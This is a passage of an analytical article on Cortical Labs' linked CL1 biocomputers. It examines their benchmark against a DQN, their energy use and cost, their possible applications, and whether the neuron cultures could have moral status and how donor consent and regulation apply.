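Fast learning matters most when a task is hard to practice many times. A program can easily repeat a simulated game thousands of times, but a robot has to carry out every move. Nield quotes Brett Kagan as saying that robots with impressive physical control still struggle to learn quickly or adapt when conditions change. Daniel Tanneberg of the Honda Research Institute Europe, who co-wrote the study, is more cautious and describes a potential that researchers can now begin to evaluate.

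The grid game tests only part of this argument. Its rules stay the same, so it measures how fast a culture learns but not how well it adapts to change. If the cultures scored about 40 per cent of the maximum, they also did not master the task.

The cultures were also fast only when measured by number of moves. A culture needs 15 to 30 minutes for 150 moves, not counting rests. An ordinary computer could probably run a network with 43 adjustable numbers through 30,000 moves in less time. Nield also notes that the technology is not yet particularly fast.

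### How much practice did each side have?

The linked units may have had much more practice than the DQN. The table shows the amount of practice in the five-episode game, which has 30 moves per episode. The HIVE rows are correct only if each unit trained separately for five episodes, which the company has not confirmed.

| Learner | Episodes | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| One culture in one trial, or the DQN compared with it | 5 | 150 |
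| DQN when it matched the cultures' score | At least 20 | At least 600 |
| Seven HIVE units | 35 | 1,050 |
| Fifteen HIVE units | 75 | 2,250 |
| DQN with the longest training | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| One culture over all its trials in the second stage | 1,280 | 38,400 |

On these assumptions, four units together would have had as much practice as the fastest-learning DQN needed to match the single cultures, and all fifteen would have had almost four times as much. A single DQN given all 2,250 moves would probably score well above 32 per cent.

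The count changes if the units learned while playing one shared game. If fifteen units vote on every move of a 150-move game, they all learn from the same 150 moves. The matching software would then be fifteen DQNs that also learn from one shared game of at most 150 moves.

With 200 times the original amount of training, the DQN levelled off at around 75 per cent of the maximum. If HIVE played the same game, that score falls between those of the voting units (about 70 per cent) and the specialist groups (about 80 per cent). A five-point difference may be due to chance, so the reported scores are consistent with linked cultures learning faster than the DQN but do not show that the cultures ended up clearly better.

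Given the last row of the table, the single cultures may also have benefited from more practice. The researchers could start each DQN with fresh random weights but could not reset a culture. Each of the five cultures in the five-episode game went through 64 settings four times, so by the end it had made more moves than the longest-trained DQN.

Counting only the 150 moves of one trial is right if a culture forgets everything between trials, but Zhou and colleagues cannot rule out that some learning carried over. Earlier practice may have been of little use, because the pulses changed from one setting to the next. Even so, we can be sure that both sides had the same interaction budget only when the cultures had never played before.

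### Did selecting the top results favour the cultures?

Zhou and colleagues compared the cultures' top results with the same top percentage of the DQN's results. This is fairer than comparing the best cultures with an average DQN, because both sides benefit from selection, but it still favours the side whose results vary more.

Suppose both sides average 20 per cent of the maximum score, with a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points for the cultures and 4.5 for the DQN. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the top 1 per cent average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The top 1 per cent of cultures would then average 40 per cent of the maximum score and the top 1 per cent of DQNs 32 per cent, although neither side is better overall.

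These numbers are invented to match the reported scores, but cultures do vary a great deal. If the researchers averaged several runs of each DQN setting but judged the cultures by single runs, luck would have raised the cultures' top scores more than the DQNs'. The researchers don't say how many times they ran each DQN setting. They report a highly significant difference between the top cultures and the top DQNs, but this can't show whether typical cultures also beat typical DQNs.

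### Would a simple rule have won?

A program that applies three fixed rules to the sensor reading should play the grid game well without learning. All of its moves would count as correct, compared with 53 per cent in the last episode for the best group of culture runs.

The program would still earn less than the maximum reward if that maximum assumes the shortest route to the food. If the food is three squares ahead and three to the left, the shortest route takes six steps and one turn, or seven moves. But if the smell depends on straight-line distance, following the sensor takes the character on a zigzag path. Even if the sensor reads "ahead" whenever two directions smell equally strong, the character makes three turns and needs nine moves. Over many such routes, the program would find food about 78 per cent as often as a perfect player, though it would do equally well on straight routes.

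This may partly explain why the DQN levelled off near 75 per cent, although the DQN may also have kept making occasional random moves. If the sensor is the main limit, HIVE's 80 per cent would be close to the best any player could do with the same information. That would be a good result for the cultures, although a few lines of code could match it.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not require a powerful algorithm. They left out "heuristic decision trees or tabular methods" because they think these cannot capture the complex learning dynamics of biological and artificial neural networks. They used the DQN to show how difficult the task is and to put the cultures' learning into perspective, not only to compare maximum scores.

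This is a good reason to leave out a hand-written rule, which does not learn, but a weaker one for leaving out tabular methods, some of which learn by trial and error as a DQN does. Tabular Q-learning uses the same kind of target as a DQN but stores its estimates in a table. With three sensor values and three actions, the table has only nine entries, so 150 moves would allow an average of almost 17 tries at each. Tabular Q-learning might therefore learn the game with no more experience than the cultures had. If it did, the claim that neurons need less experience than software would be false for this task.

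### What would a fair test look like?

To judge HIVE as a group, the company should compare it with a group of DQNs. The DQNs could start from different random weights and vote on each move, or specialise in different actions as HIVE's units did. Voting raised the cultures' score from 40 to 70 per cent. If it raised the DQNs' score by the same factor, they would go from 32 to 56 per cent, and the cultures' lead would shrink from 38 percentage points to 14. The actual gain would depend on how often the DQNs made the same mistakes as each other.

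Both groups should learn from the same total number of moves, on the same sequences of food positions. The cultures should be new to the game, and the company should choose all settings beforehand and publish every run. It should also report the scores after each episode, because one side may learn faster while the other reaches a higher final score.

The software should include methods designed for scarce data. The simplest addition is a DQN with experience replay. Another is a program that records what usually happens after each combination of sensor value and action, and plans its moves from those records. Tabular Q-learning and the three fixed rules would take little extra work, and the fixed rules' scores would show how much of the maximum score a player can realistically reach with this sensor.

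Kagan's argument about adaptation needs a different test. Halfway through the game, the researchers could reverse the sensor without warning, so that the signal for "left" means "right" and vice versa. The three fixed rules would then send the character the wrong way, while the cultures and the learning programs would have to learn the reversed signals. The number of moves each needed to regain its earlier score would measure its ability to adapt, which Kagan believes robots lack.

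## Would linked CL1s save energy or find practical use?

HIVE is unlikely to save energy on the grid game, because an ordinary chip can run a program that scores about as well using far less power. Linking CL1s makes the most practical sense for tasks where each decision has to be reliable, such as steering a robot. Drug tests and most disease models need many separate cultures instead.

### How much power do fifteen units use?

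Fifteen CL1s draw about 340 watts. Zhou and colleagues collected 96,186 power readings from 67 units over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts per unit. Two press figures are slightly higher. Stan gives about 25 watts and Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells* gives 30. The "few watts" in Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available* is much too low.

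For comparison, Zhou and colleagues quote 579 to 641 watts for a workstation with a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI. They take this range from a paper on recommender systems, the programs that suggest products or films.

| Equipment | Power (watts) |
|---|---|
| One CL1, median | 22.7 |
| Seven CL1s, as in the symbol test | 159 |
| Fifteen CL1s | 340 |
| Twenty CL1s, as in the Singapore rack | 454 |
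| One GPU workstation | 579–641 |
| 120 CL1s, as in Melbourne | 2,724 |

HIVE's units therefore use a little over half as much power as one such workstation. The measurements cover the CL1s but not the computer that coordinates them or the laboratory that grows the cells, with its incubators, freezers and sterile cabinets.

Almost none of the 22.7 watts goes to the neurons. A human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts and has about 86 billion neurons. If cultured neurons use energy at the same rate, 200,000 of them need less than 50 millionths of a watt. The rest of the power runs the electronics and life support. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of unconventional hardware for neural computing, notes that this kind of overhead offsets the energy advantage of living tissue. Linking CL1s does not reduce the overhead per unit, because each unit is self-contained.

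### How much energy does the grid game take?

A game of 150 moves takes a culture 15 to 30 minutes. At 22.7 watts, one CL1 uses 20,000 to 41,000 joules in that time. If all fifteen units play together, they use 306,000 to 613,000 joules.

The eight-neuron DQN from the single-culture study should need fewer than a thousand arithmetic operations to choose a move and learn from it. After 30,000 moves of training, it reached about 75 per cent of the maximum score, roughly the same as the linked units. That training would take at most 30 million operations. A microcontroller, the type of small chip found in household appliances, can do a million operations per second on less than a watt, so it would finish the training within half a minute and use less than 30 joules. Fifteen CL1s would use at least ten thousand times as much energy for a single game.

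This rough estimate leaves out the small amount of computation needed to simulate the game, and it is unclear how many units produced HIVE's scores or how long they practised. But the gap is so large that these details hardly matter. The GPU workstation is the wrong comparison for this task because nobody needs one to run such a small program.

Linking also increases the power used per point scored. In the grid game, specialist groups doubled the score but used up to fifteen times the power. The trade-off was better in the symbol test, where errors fell to about a twentieth with seven times the power.

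### Why is there no figure for energy per computation?

Engineers usually rate processors by floating-point operations per second (FLOPS) per watt. A floating-point operation is one calculation with decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Zhou and colleagues argue that this measure does not work for neurons because neurons process information through continuous, partly random biochemical processes instead of separate calculations, and because nobody yet knows exactly how they compute.

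The paper mentions an estimate that the brain performs about a billion billion such operations per second. Scaled down to 200,000 neurons, that would be more than two trillion per second for one culture. But even at their best, cultures got only about half their moves right in the simple grid game, so the estimate does not measure useful work on a task.

Cortical Labs expects a fair comparison to favour neurons eventually. *Brain Organoid Computing* (2025) attributes the brain's efficiency to neurons working in parallel and computing through spikes, so they respond to events instead of following a constant clock. Neurons also store and process information in the same place, whereas a conventional computer spends energy moving data between memory and processor. If cultures also need less training, as Cortical Labs argues, that could save energy too. Zhou and colleagues expect fair benchmarks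 to become possible once researchers better understand how neurons process information.

Researchers could already make a simpler comparison by measuring the electricity each system uses to reach the same score on the same task, without knowing how either one computes. The DQN would use less on the grid game. But a harder task might need a much larger AI program, while a CL1's power use might hardly change. The middle 80 per cent of the company's readings lay between 18.0 and 23.8 watts, which suggests that most of that power use is fixed. The company's argument therefore depends on finding a task that a culture can learn but a conventional computer cannot do on 23 watts.

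The existing claims omit this step. Hon Weng Chong told Information Age that a CL1 uses far less power than the GPUs in AI data centres. This is true, but low power use alone does not show efficiency, since a pocket calculator uses even less. Stan points out that the announcement of the Singapore rack promised energy savings without giving any energy figures. Edwards more cautiously calls energy efficiency a potential benefit that needs further investigation.

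### What do fifteen units cost?

Fifteen CL1s cost US$525,000 at $35,000 each, a price that TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026) still gave a year after the launch. Buyers of a 30-unit rack pay $20,000 per unit, according to Slashdot's *World-First Biocomputing Platform Hits the Market*, so thirty units cost only $75,000 more than fifteen bought singly. Renting costs $300 per unit per week, or $4,500 for fifteen. Buying a single unit costs as much as renting one for a little over two years, not counting the owner's spending on cells, nutrient solution and staff.

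Electricity is a tiny part of the cost of a HIVE. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, running fifteen CL1s all year costs about $600, compared with $1,000 to $1,100 for a GPU workstation. Even if the two did the same work, the saving would take about a thousand years to pay for the units. Lower power use could matter for a large data centre with a limited electricity supply, but at current prices it is not a financial reason to buy a HIVE.

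Finding settings that work adds to the cost. The 4,000 hours that Zhou and colleagues needed for one simple game would cost about $7,000 at the rental price. Users would pay this only once per task if the same settings work for new cultures, but they would pay it for every new batch of cells if each batch needs its own search.

### How much work is it to keep the cells alive?

Chong described keeping cells alive outside the laboratory as "laborious and time-consuming" and compared the problem to plumbing. If someone changed the nutrient solution by hand every day, as was done for most cultures in the grid study, and spent ten minutes on each unit, fifteen units would take two and a half hours a day.

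The cells may last longer than the official lifetime of up to six months. Chong told Information Age that staff have to replace a CL1's tubing every five to six months, but that the company has kept cells alive for 500 days. If the six months include the 60 days that cultures in the grid study spent maturing on the chip, each culture can work for only about four months, and a fifteen-unit system needs a new one every eight days on average. With a lifetime of 500 days, it needs one about once a month.

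Linking helps here because a voting group can continue with fourteen cultures while staff replace the fifteenth. The new culture still has to learn the task and may lower the group's score until it does. Staff would also need to use cultures of different ages so that they do not all wear out together.

### What are the Melbourne and Singapore racks used for?

Cortical Cloud customers run their own experiments on the 120 CL1s in Melbourne, which Cortical Labs built up from September 2025. The *Doom* project grew out of a Stanford University hackathon that had early access to the service.

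The twenty units in Singapore are at the Life Sciences Institute of the National University of Singapore. According to NUS Medicine (2026), the university's medical school, the neuroscientist Rickie Patani supervises the cell culture, while DayOne designed and supports the infrastructure. DayOne also promised capital and strategic advice. More than 80 guests saw a live demonstration on 6 August. Patani hopes the rack will speed up drug discovery and research into neurological diseases.

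This rack is meant as a first step toward a commercial installation. In March, Chong spoke of about 1,000 units in Singapore and hoped the project would take shape around September. Entrepreneur's *DayOne Moves Biological Computing From Lab to Server Rack in Singapore* reports that the next step depends on how well the technology performs. A thousand units would draw about 23 kilowatts, less than a quarter of what a single high-density AI rack can use. At the per-unit rack price, they would cost $20 million.

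None of these accounts describes the units in either place working together on a task. A rack of CL1s is already useful, though, because many people can run separate experiments on it at once. The 4,000 hours of the grid study would take one unit more than five months, but twenty units a little over eight days. Cloud customers of Cortical Labs could also link CL1s themselves if they wrote the software.

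### Would linking help with drug tests?

Drug testing is among the most developed proposed uses. Brett Kagan argues that researchers often have little idea during testing whether a drug for a neurological or psychiatric disease will help. If a culture of neurons performs a task, researchers can measure how a drug affects both what the neurons can do and how often they fire.

Communications of the ACM's *Could biocomputers revolutionize scientific research* describes an experiment in which Kagan and colleagues tried three epilepsy drugs on DishBrain. All three changed the neurons' spontaneous firing, but only carbamazepine, at one dose, significantly improved their gameplay. Recording only their firing would not have shown that difference.

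Drug tests need many cultures, but linking them would make the results less reliable. To measure a drug's effect, researchers compare treated cultures with untreated ones, and each culture has to count as a separate observation. In a linked group, an untreated culture's input would depend partly on what the treated ones did. HIVE is also supposed to let the group make up for its weak members, which could hide the damage done by a harmful drug.

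More separate units make the test more sensitive. If individual cultures have a standard deviation of σ and each group contains *n* of them, the standard error of the difference between the two group averages is

σ × √(2/*n*)

As a rule of thumb, an effect has to be about twice the standard error of the difference between groups to stand out from chance. With seven cultures in each group, which would take fourteen of HIVE's fifteen units, the drug would have to change performance by about 1.1σ, more than the usual spread between cultures. The figure falls to 0.9σ with ten in each group, as in the Singapore rack, and to 0.4σ with sixty, as in Melbourne.

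### Could linked cultures model diseases?

Most disease models also need separate cultures. Researchers can turn a patient's cells into neurons that carry the patient's genes, then compare them with neurons from healthy people. Neowin's *This is an actual "living" computer, sort of* reports that cultures modelling epilepsy regained their ability to learn after treatment with epilepsy drugs. The article attributes this result to the CL1, but it may come from the DishBrain experiment.

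Linking CL1s could help researchers study diseases that disturb communication between parts of the brain. For example, they could grow cortical neurons in one CL1 and hippocampal neurons in another, and use software to pass signals between them. They could then delay or weaken the signals and see how each culture responds. This would require direct signals between cultures, which HIVE may or may not have. Because software would replace the nerve fibres that connect real brain regions, the experiment could not show how a disease damages those fibres. Organoids joined by living fibres are better suited to studying that damage.

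### Could linked cultures steer a robot?

Robot control is the clearest case for linking CL1s, because a robot that makes the right move only half the time is useless or dangerous. Chong sees opportunities in drones and robots that must operate in real time, and Zhou and colleagues name robot control as a long-term aim. The CL1 can connect to cameras and motors, and the Braille experiment showed that organoids' responses can carry information from a robot's touch sensor. In a linked network, voting could reduce errors, and specialist groups could handle different senses.

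Speed is a more serious obstacle than accuracy. At the pace of the grid game, a robot travelling at one metre per second would cover 6 to 12 metres between two decisions. Stimulation and feedback take up that time, while the electronics add less than a millisecond of delay, according to Neowin. Control can be much faster, as in the Pong experiment, but nobody knows whether HIVE's gains would hold at that speed. Units that vote can respond at the same time, so voting adds little delay, but passing signals from one culture to the next would slow the robot further.

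Fifteen units would also draw a lot of power for a mobile machine. A one-kilowatt-hour battery would run them for less than three hours, even with the motors off. The cultures could stay in the laboratory and steer the machine by radio, but then one lost connection would cut the machine off from all fifteen at once.

### Is there a case for low-power computing?

In the NUS Medicine statement, Chong describes biological computers as a supplement to AI where data are scarce, and lists cybersecurity and fraud detection among the possible uses. The statement gives no test results for either. Chong also says biological computers are not meant to replace silicon, and Bloomberg says any challenge to mainstream technology is years or decades away.

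Linking the units would slow fraud detection. If a unit takes six seconds per decision, fifteen units working separately can check 216,000 payments a day, but only 14,400 if they all vote on every payment. At the 99 per cent accuracy of the symbol test, they would still get about 144 of those wrong. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, only about 14 of the 14,400 would be frauds, so most alarms would be false. An ordinary computer can check 14,400 payments in seconds.

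Linking does provide more electrodes. *Beyond Silicon* identifies the small number of electrodes as a bottleneck, and fifteen units have about 900 instead of 60. A group could therefore be given a more complex task, with each culture receiving a different part. To keep power use low, Cortical Labs would probably have to redesign the hardware so that many cultures share one set of pumps, heaters and electronics.

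## Could linked cultures of human neurons have moral status?

HIVE's cultures probably have no moral status, and linking them changes little if software only combines their outputs. Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake. Many philosophers think animals have moral status because they are sentient, meaning that some of their experiences feel good or bad to them. Nobody has shown that a flat culture of neurons experiences anything, though there is no reliable test for whether one does.

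### The dispute over "sentience"

The title of the 2022 Pong paper said that neurons in a dish "exhibit sentience". Kagan and colleagues defined this as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They took the phrase from a 2020 paper in which Karl Friston and others explain that it does not refer to subjective experience. Kagan and colleagues were therefore claiming that the cultures received signals and adjusted to them, not that the cultures felt anything.

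Thirty researchers objected in *Neuron*, which had published the paper. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), they defended the negative reaction among scientists as legitimate and questioned the central claim that a single layer of neurons can display "intelligent and sentient behavior".

Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used "sentience" to mean less than it usually does. They pointed out that "surprise" and "belief" also have technical meanings in Friston's theory, and that they had added a clear definition of sentience to the peer-reviewed version of their earlier paper. They agreed that misunderstandings should not fuel ethical debates, and proposed that papers include glossaries until the field settles on standard terms.

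The definition makes the claim much more modest, but most readers of a title will assume the ordinary meaning. Uppsala University's Ethics Blog notes that the claim attracted attention for something the researchers didn't mean. According to New Atlas' *Inventor ponders ethics of wiring human brain tissue into computers*, the company also used the idea of sentience in some of its advertising, which is hard to reconcile with intending a modest claim. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) avoids the word "sentience" because some people use it for mere responsiveness and others for experiences that feel good or bad. Only the second meaning matters for moral status.

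### The case against experience in a dish

*Neural Organoids* examines three ways of arguing that lab-grown neural tissue could be sentient: comparing it with animals, applying theories that link brain activity to consciousness, and starting from a philosophical theory of what consciousness is. It finds that none makes a convincing case for sentience in current organoids. CL1 cultures are flat and have even less structure than organoids.

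The comparison with animals fails mainly because a culture of cortical neurons has no body to protect. It also has no nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect damage. Scientists who think that crabs or octopuses feel pain cite nociceptors, the pathways that carry their signals to the brain, and behaviour such as tending a wound.

The argument from behaviour is less clear for a CL1 than for an organoid with no outputs, because the CL1's closed loop lets the culture act. Learning new ways to avoid a harmful stimulus is one accepted sign of pain in animals. The Pong cultures did something similar when they played better and so received fewer random pulses. But a DQN also learns to avoid penalties, and few people think it suffers. In a 2022 comment for the Science Media Centre, the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones described what the Pong cultures did as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically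 important) circuit responses".

Theories of consciousness give no clear answer. One review counted 22 of them, and many of the best-known assume a brain with specialised regions. Some researchers have turned theories into measurements. One of these, the perturbational complexity index, measures how hard it is to compress the brain's response to a pulse, and doctors have used it to look for consciousness in unresponsive patients. Researchers could check the index on people who were clearly awake or unconscious, but they can't check it on cultures in the same way because no culture is known to be conscious. Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues warn in *The Technology, Opportunities and Challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence* that systems without consciousness could meet similar mathematical criteria.

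Some researchers had proposed criticality, a state on the edge between order and chaos, as a marker of consciousness. In Brett Kagan's work, neuron cultures showed it strongly while playing Pong. Kagan told New Atlas that criticality is therefore just what happens to a complex system in a structured environment. This is plausible, since non-living systems can also be critical. But the cultures' result counts against the marker only if we already know that the cultures are not conscious. If researchers reject every marker that cultures show, no result could count as evidence that cultures are conscious.

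The cells' human origin matters less than headlines suggest. Human DNA does not give a culture human experiences, because the culture lacks a human body and the organisation of a human brain. The bioethicist Tamra Lysaght says in a Hiroshima University statement that even human-like intelligence would not necessarily give a biological computer moral status.

### How much precaution does uncertainty justify?

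The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that precautions should be proportionate to the evidence for sentience and the possible harm. Under his proposed "brainstem rule", an organoid becomes a "sentience candidate" if it develops or connects to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. This means we should take seriously the possibility that it is sentient. Researchers might then need an ethical review that weighs harms against benefits, or regulators might ban that type of organoid. Birch considers current organoids unlikely to be sentient because of their organisation rather than their size.

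The published recipes for CL1 cultures contain cortical and hippocampal neurons but no brainstem, so HIVE's cultures would not be candidates if they follow those recipes. But a laboratory might grow brainstem neurons in one CL1 and cortical neurons in another, then pass signals between them through software. It is unclear whether the cortical neurons would then count as connected to a brainstem.

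The bioethicist Tsutomu Sawai and colleagues want stronger protection, and have urged researchers to treat human brain organoids as if they were conscious for as long as it is uncertain whether they are. *Neural Organoids* replies that "possible" can mean either "not ruled out" or "supported by evidence", and that only the second should trigger precautions. Strict rules could also delay treatments for brain diseases. This is a good objection to bans, but a weaker one to measures that require almost no money or effort.

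One such measure concerns the feedback. *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023) argues that DishBrain's design may risk causing artificial suffering if its creators' assumptions are right. The creators assume that cultures act to avoid unpredictable input, and they use such input as a penalty. A system can avoid something without feeling anything, so this does not show that the cultures suffer. But if they did feel anything, the penalty would be the first place to look for suffering.

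Cultures can receive a lot of this penalty. In the published grid game, every move that doesn't bring the character closer to the food leads to random pulses. If a culture's moves were random, about a third would be forward and roughly half of those would bring the character closer, so about five moves in six would end in random pulses. Because feedback takes up two thirds of each move, the culture would spend more than half its playing time receiving these pulses.

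Cortical Labs could easily reduce this exposure by giving no penalty after a correct turn, which might also help the cultures learn. The company could also test silence as a penalty, as in the second Pong experiment.

### Can information processing rule out agency?

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a test that does not depend on what a system is made of. They sort systems into three classes:

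| Class | What the system does with its input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Passes it on, perhaps stronger or weaker, without using memory | Simple reflex |
| II | Transforms it by a fixed rule, which may use memory | Blindsight, in which people respond to things they are not aware of seeing |
| III | Transforms it by a rule that changes with the system's own past responses | Standard models of biological neural networks |

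They write the simplest Class III system as

*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + εₜ

*T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

Here *I* is the input, *R* the response, *T* the transformation and ε random noise. The second line distinguishes Class III. After each response, a rule *G* updates the transformation for the next input. A culture in the grid game would belong to Class III if its earlier responses changed how it reacts to, say, 22 pulses per second. If its way of responding never changed, it would be in Class II at most, and the test would rule out agency.

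The test can therefore exclude a simple thermostat but not a culture that learns, so better evidence of learning from Cortical Labs would make its cultures harder to exclude. But passing the test means little, because the paper's own Class III demonstration is a simulated electronic component that adjusts its sensitivity without learning, and a DQN in training would also seem to pass.

The result for HIVE also depends on what counts as part of the system. If the coordinating program gives more weight to units that have often been right, HIVE as a whole could be in Class III even if no culture ever changes. Researchers would need to test each culture separately from the program.

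Ruling out agency would not settle whether a system has moral status. The paper holds that a system has moral status only if it has conscious agency. But if moral status depends on sentience instead, a being that could suffer but not act would still have it, and a test for agency could miss that being.

### What does linking change?

HIVE's cultures probably began with about three million neurons in total, while a honeybee's brain has at most about a million. A single culture of 200,000 neurons has more than a fruit fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000. But scientists who think bees may be sentient base this on how bees behave and how their brains combine information, not on how many neurons they have. The human cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, yet most researchers think it contributes little or nothing to consciousness.

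Adding up neurons across machines is even less informative. The 120 CL1s in Melbourne would hold 24 million neurons at 200,000 each, more than the 14 million in a mouse's cortex. But those units can run unrelated experiments for different customers, so being in the same building does not make them one brain.

The same applies to HIVE if a program only collects the cultures' answers. Fifteen people who vote from separate rooms do not become a sixteenth person. HIVE could then contain at most fifteen subjects, and the moral question would be the same as for fifteen single CL1s.

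More cultures could still mean more harm if each one were sentient. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of being sentient. Cultures grown in the same way are probably either all sentient or all not, so the chance that any of the fifteen is sentient would be close to 1 per cent, but in that case all fifteen could be harmed. If the chances were independent, there would be a 14 per cent chance that at least one was sentient.

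Exchanging signals could change the question of moral status, because the cultures might then form a larger whole. According to integrated information theory, a system is conscious as a whole only if its parts affect one another in a way that dividing it would destroy. A program that only reads the cultures' answers does not connect them in this way. Global workspace theory instead emphasises broadcasting information to many specialised systems at once. HIVE's specialist groups may slightly resemble this, but so would a team of DQNs that shared its results.

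Even cultures without a direct link can affect one another through the game, but they can pass on very little information this way. With three possible sensor values and two types of feedback, each move can convey at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. A move takes at least six seconds, so the rate is less than half a bit per second. By comparison, about 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, and researchers still disagree about whether cutting them creates two separate minds.

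A direct link could carry more information, though only through about sixty electrodes per culture. When Cortical Labs tests more connections, it should report which signals pass between cultures and how much one culture's activity changes another's. If turning off the link changed only the final vote, there would be little reason to think of the cultures as one subject.

Linking might also change how many random pulses each culture receives as a penalty. If all units receive feedback based on the group's move, a better group score should mean fewer pulses for each culture. But a culture that favoured the right move would still receive them whenever the others outvoted it.

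### Did the donors agree, and who oversees the work?

The people who donate the blood or skin cells that are turned into neurons certainly have moral status, so their consent matters whether or not the cultures can feel. Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues think concerns about donors should be manageable if donors are well informed, give consent and can negotiate compensation, because donating is minimally invasive. They also note that most existing stem cell lines come from people of European ancestry, so results from drug tests on those lines may not apply equally well to everyone.

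According to Губайловский, in the Russian news report *Ученые создают компьютеры, работающие на основе органоидов мозга, но есть проблема*, donors have not given informed consent for the use of their cells in computing. Someone who gave skin for medical research may not have expected a company to rent out neurons grown from it or have them play *Doom*. A single donation could supply many machines for years, and the cells would be difficult to recall if the donor objected. Kagan told New Atlas that Cortical Labs can grow cells from a consenting donor, but did not explain what the consent covers. The company could clarify much of this by publishing the consent form for the cell lines it uses.

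Existing rules mostly protect donors and animals, not cultures for their own sake. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, said in 2021 that it saw no evidence of consciousness or pain in neural organoids that would justify specialised review. It asked researchers to watch for new concerns as organoids become more complex. Its 2025 update covered lab-grown models of human embryos, not computing on neurons.

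Opinions differ on whether this is enough. *Integrating neural organoids and AI* (2026) calls some ethical worries about connecting organoids to AI exaggerated, while *Brain farming*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for pre-emptive action. Kagan favours a tiered approach that could treat different grades of sentience differently, but told New Atlas that "no one can regulate this yet because we don't understand it well enough".

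That is a reason not to write detailed rules about consciousness, but simpler rules do not require a theory of it. A regulator could require companies to report the types of cells they use, the stimulation they use as a penalty and any signals they pass between cultures. Remote access makes such rules more urgent. University researchers may have to answer to an ethics committee, but an independent programmer like Sean Cole, who connected *Doom* to a CL1, usually does not. For such customers, the company renting out the cultures may be the only one able to check an experiment before it starts.
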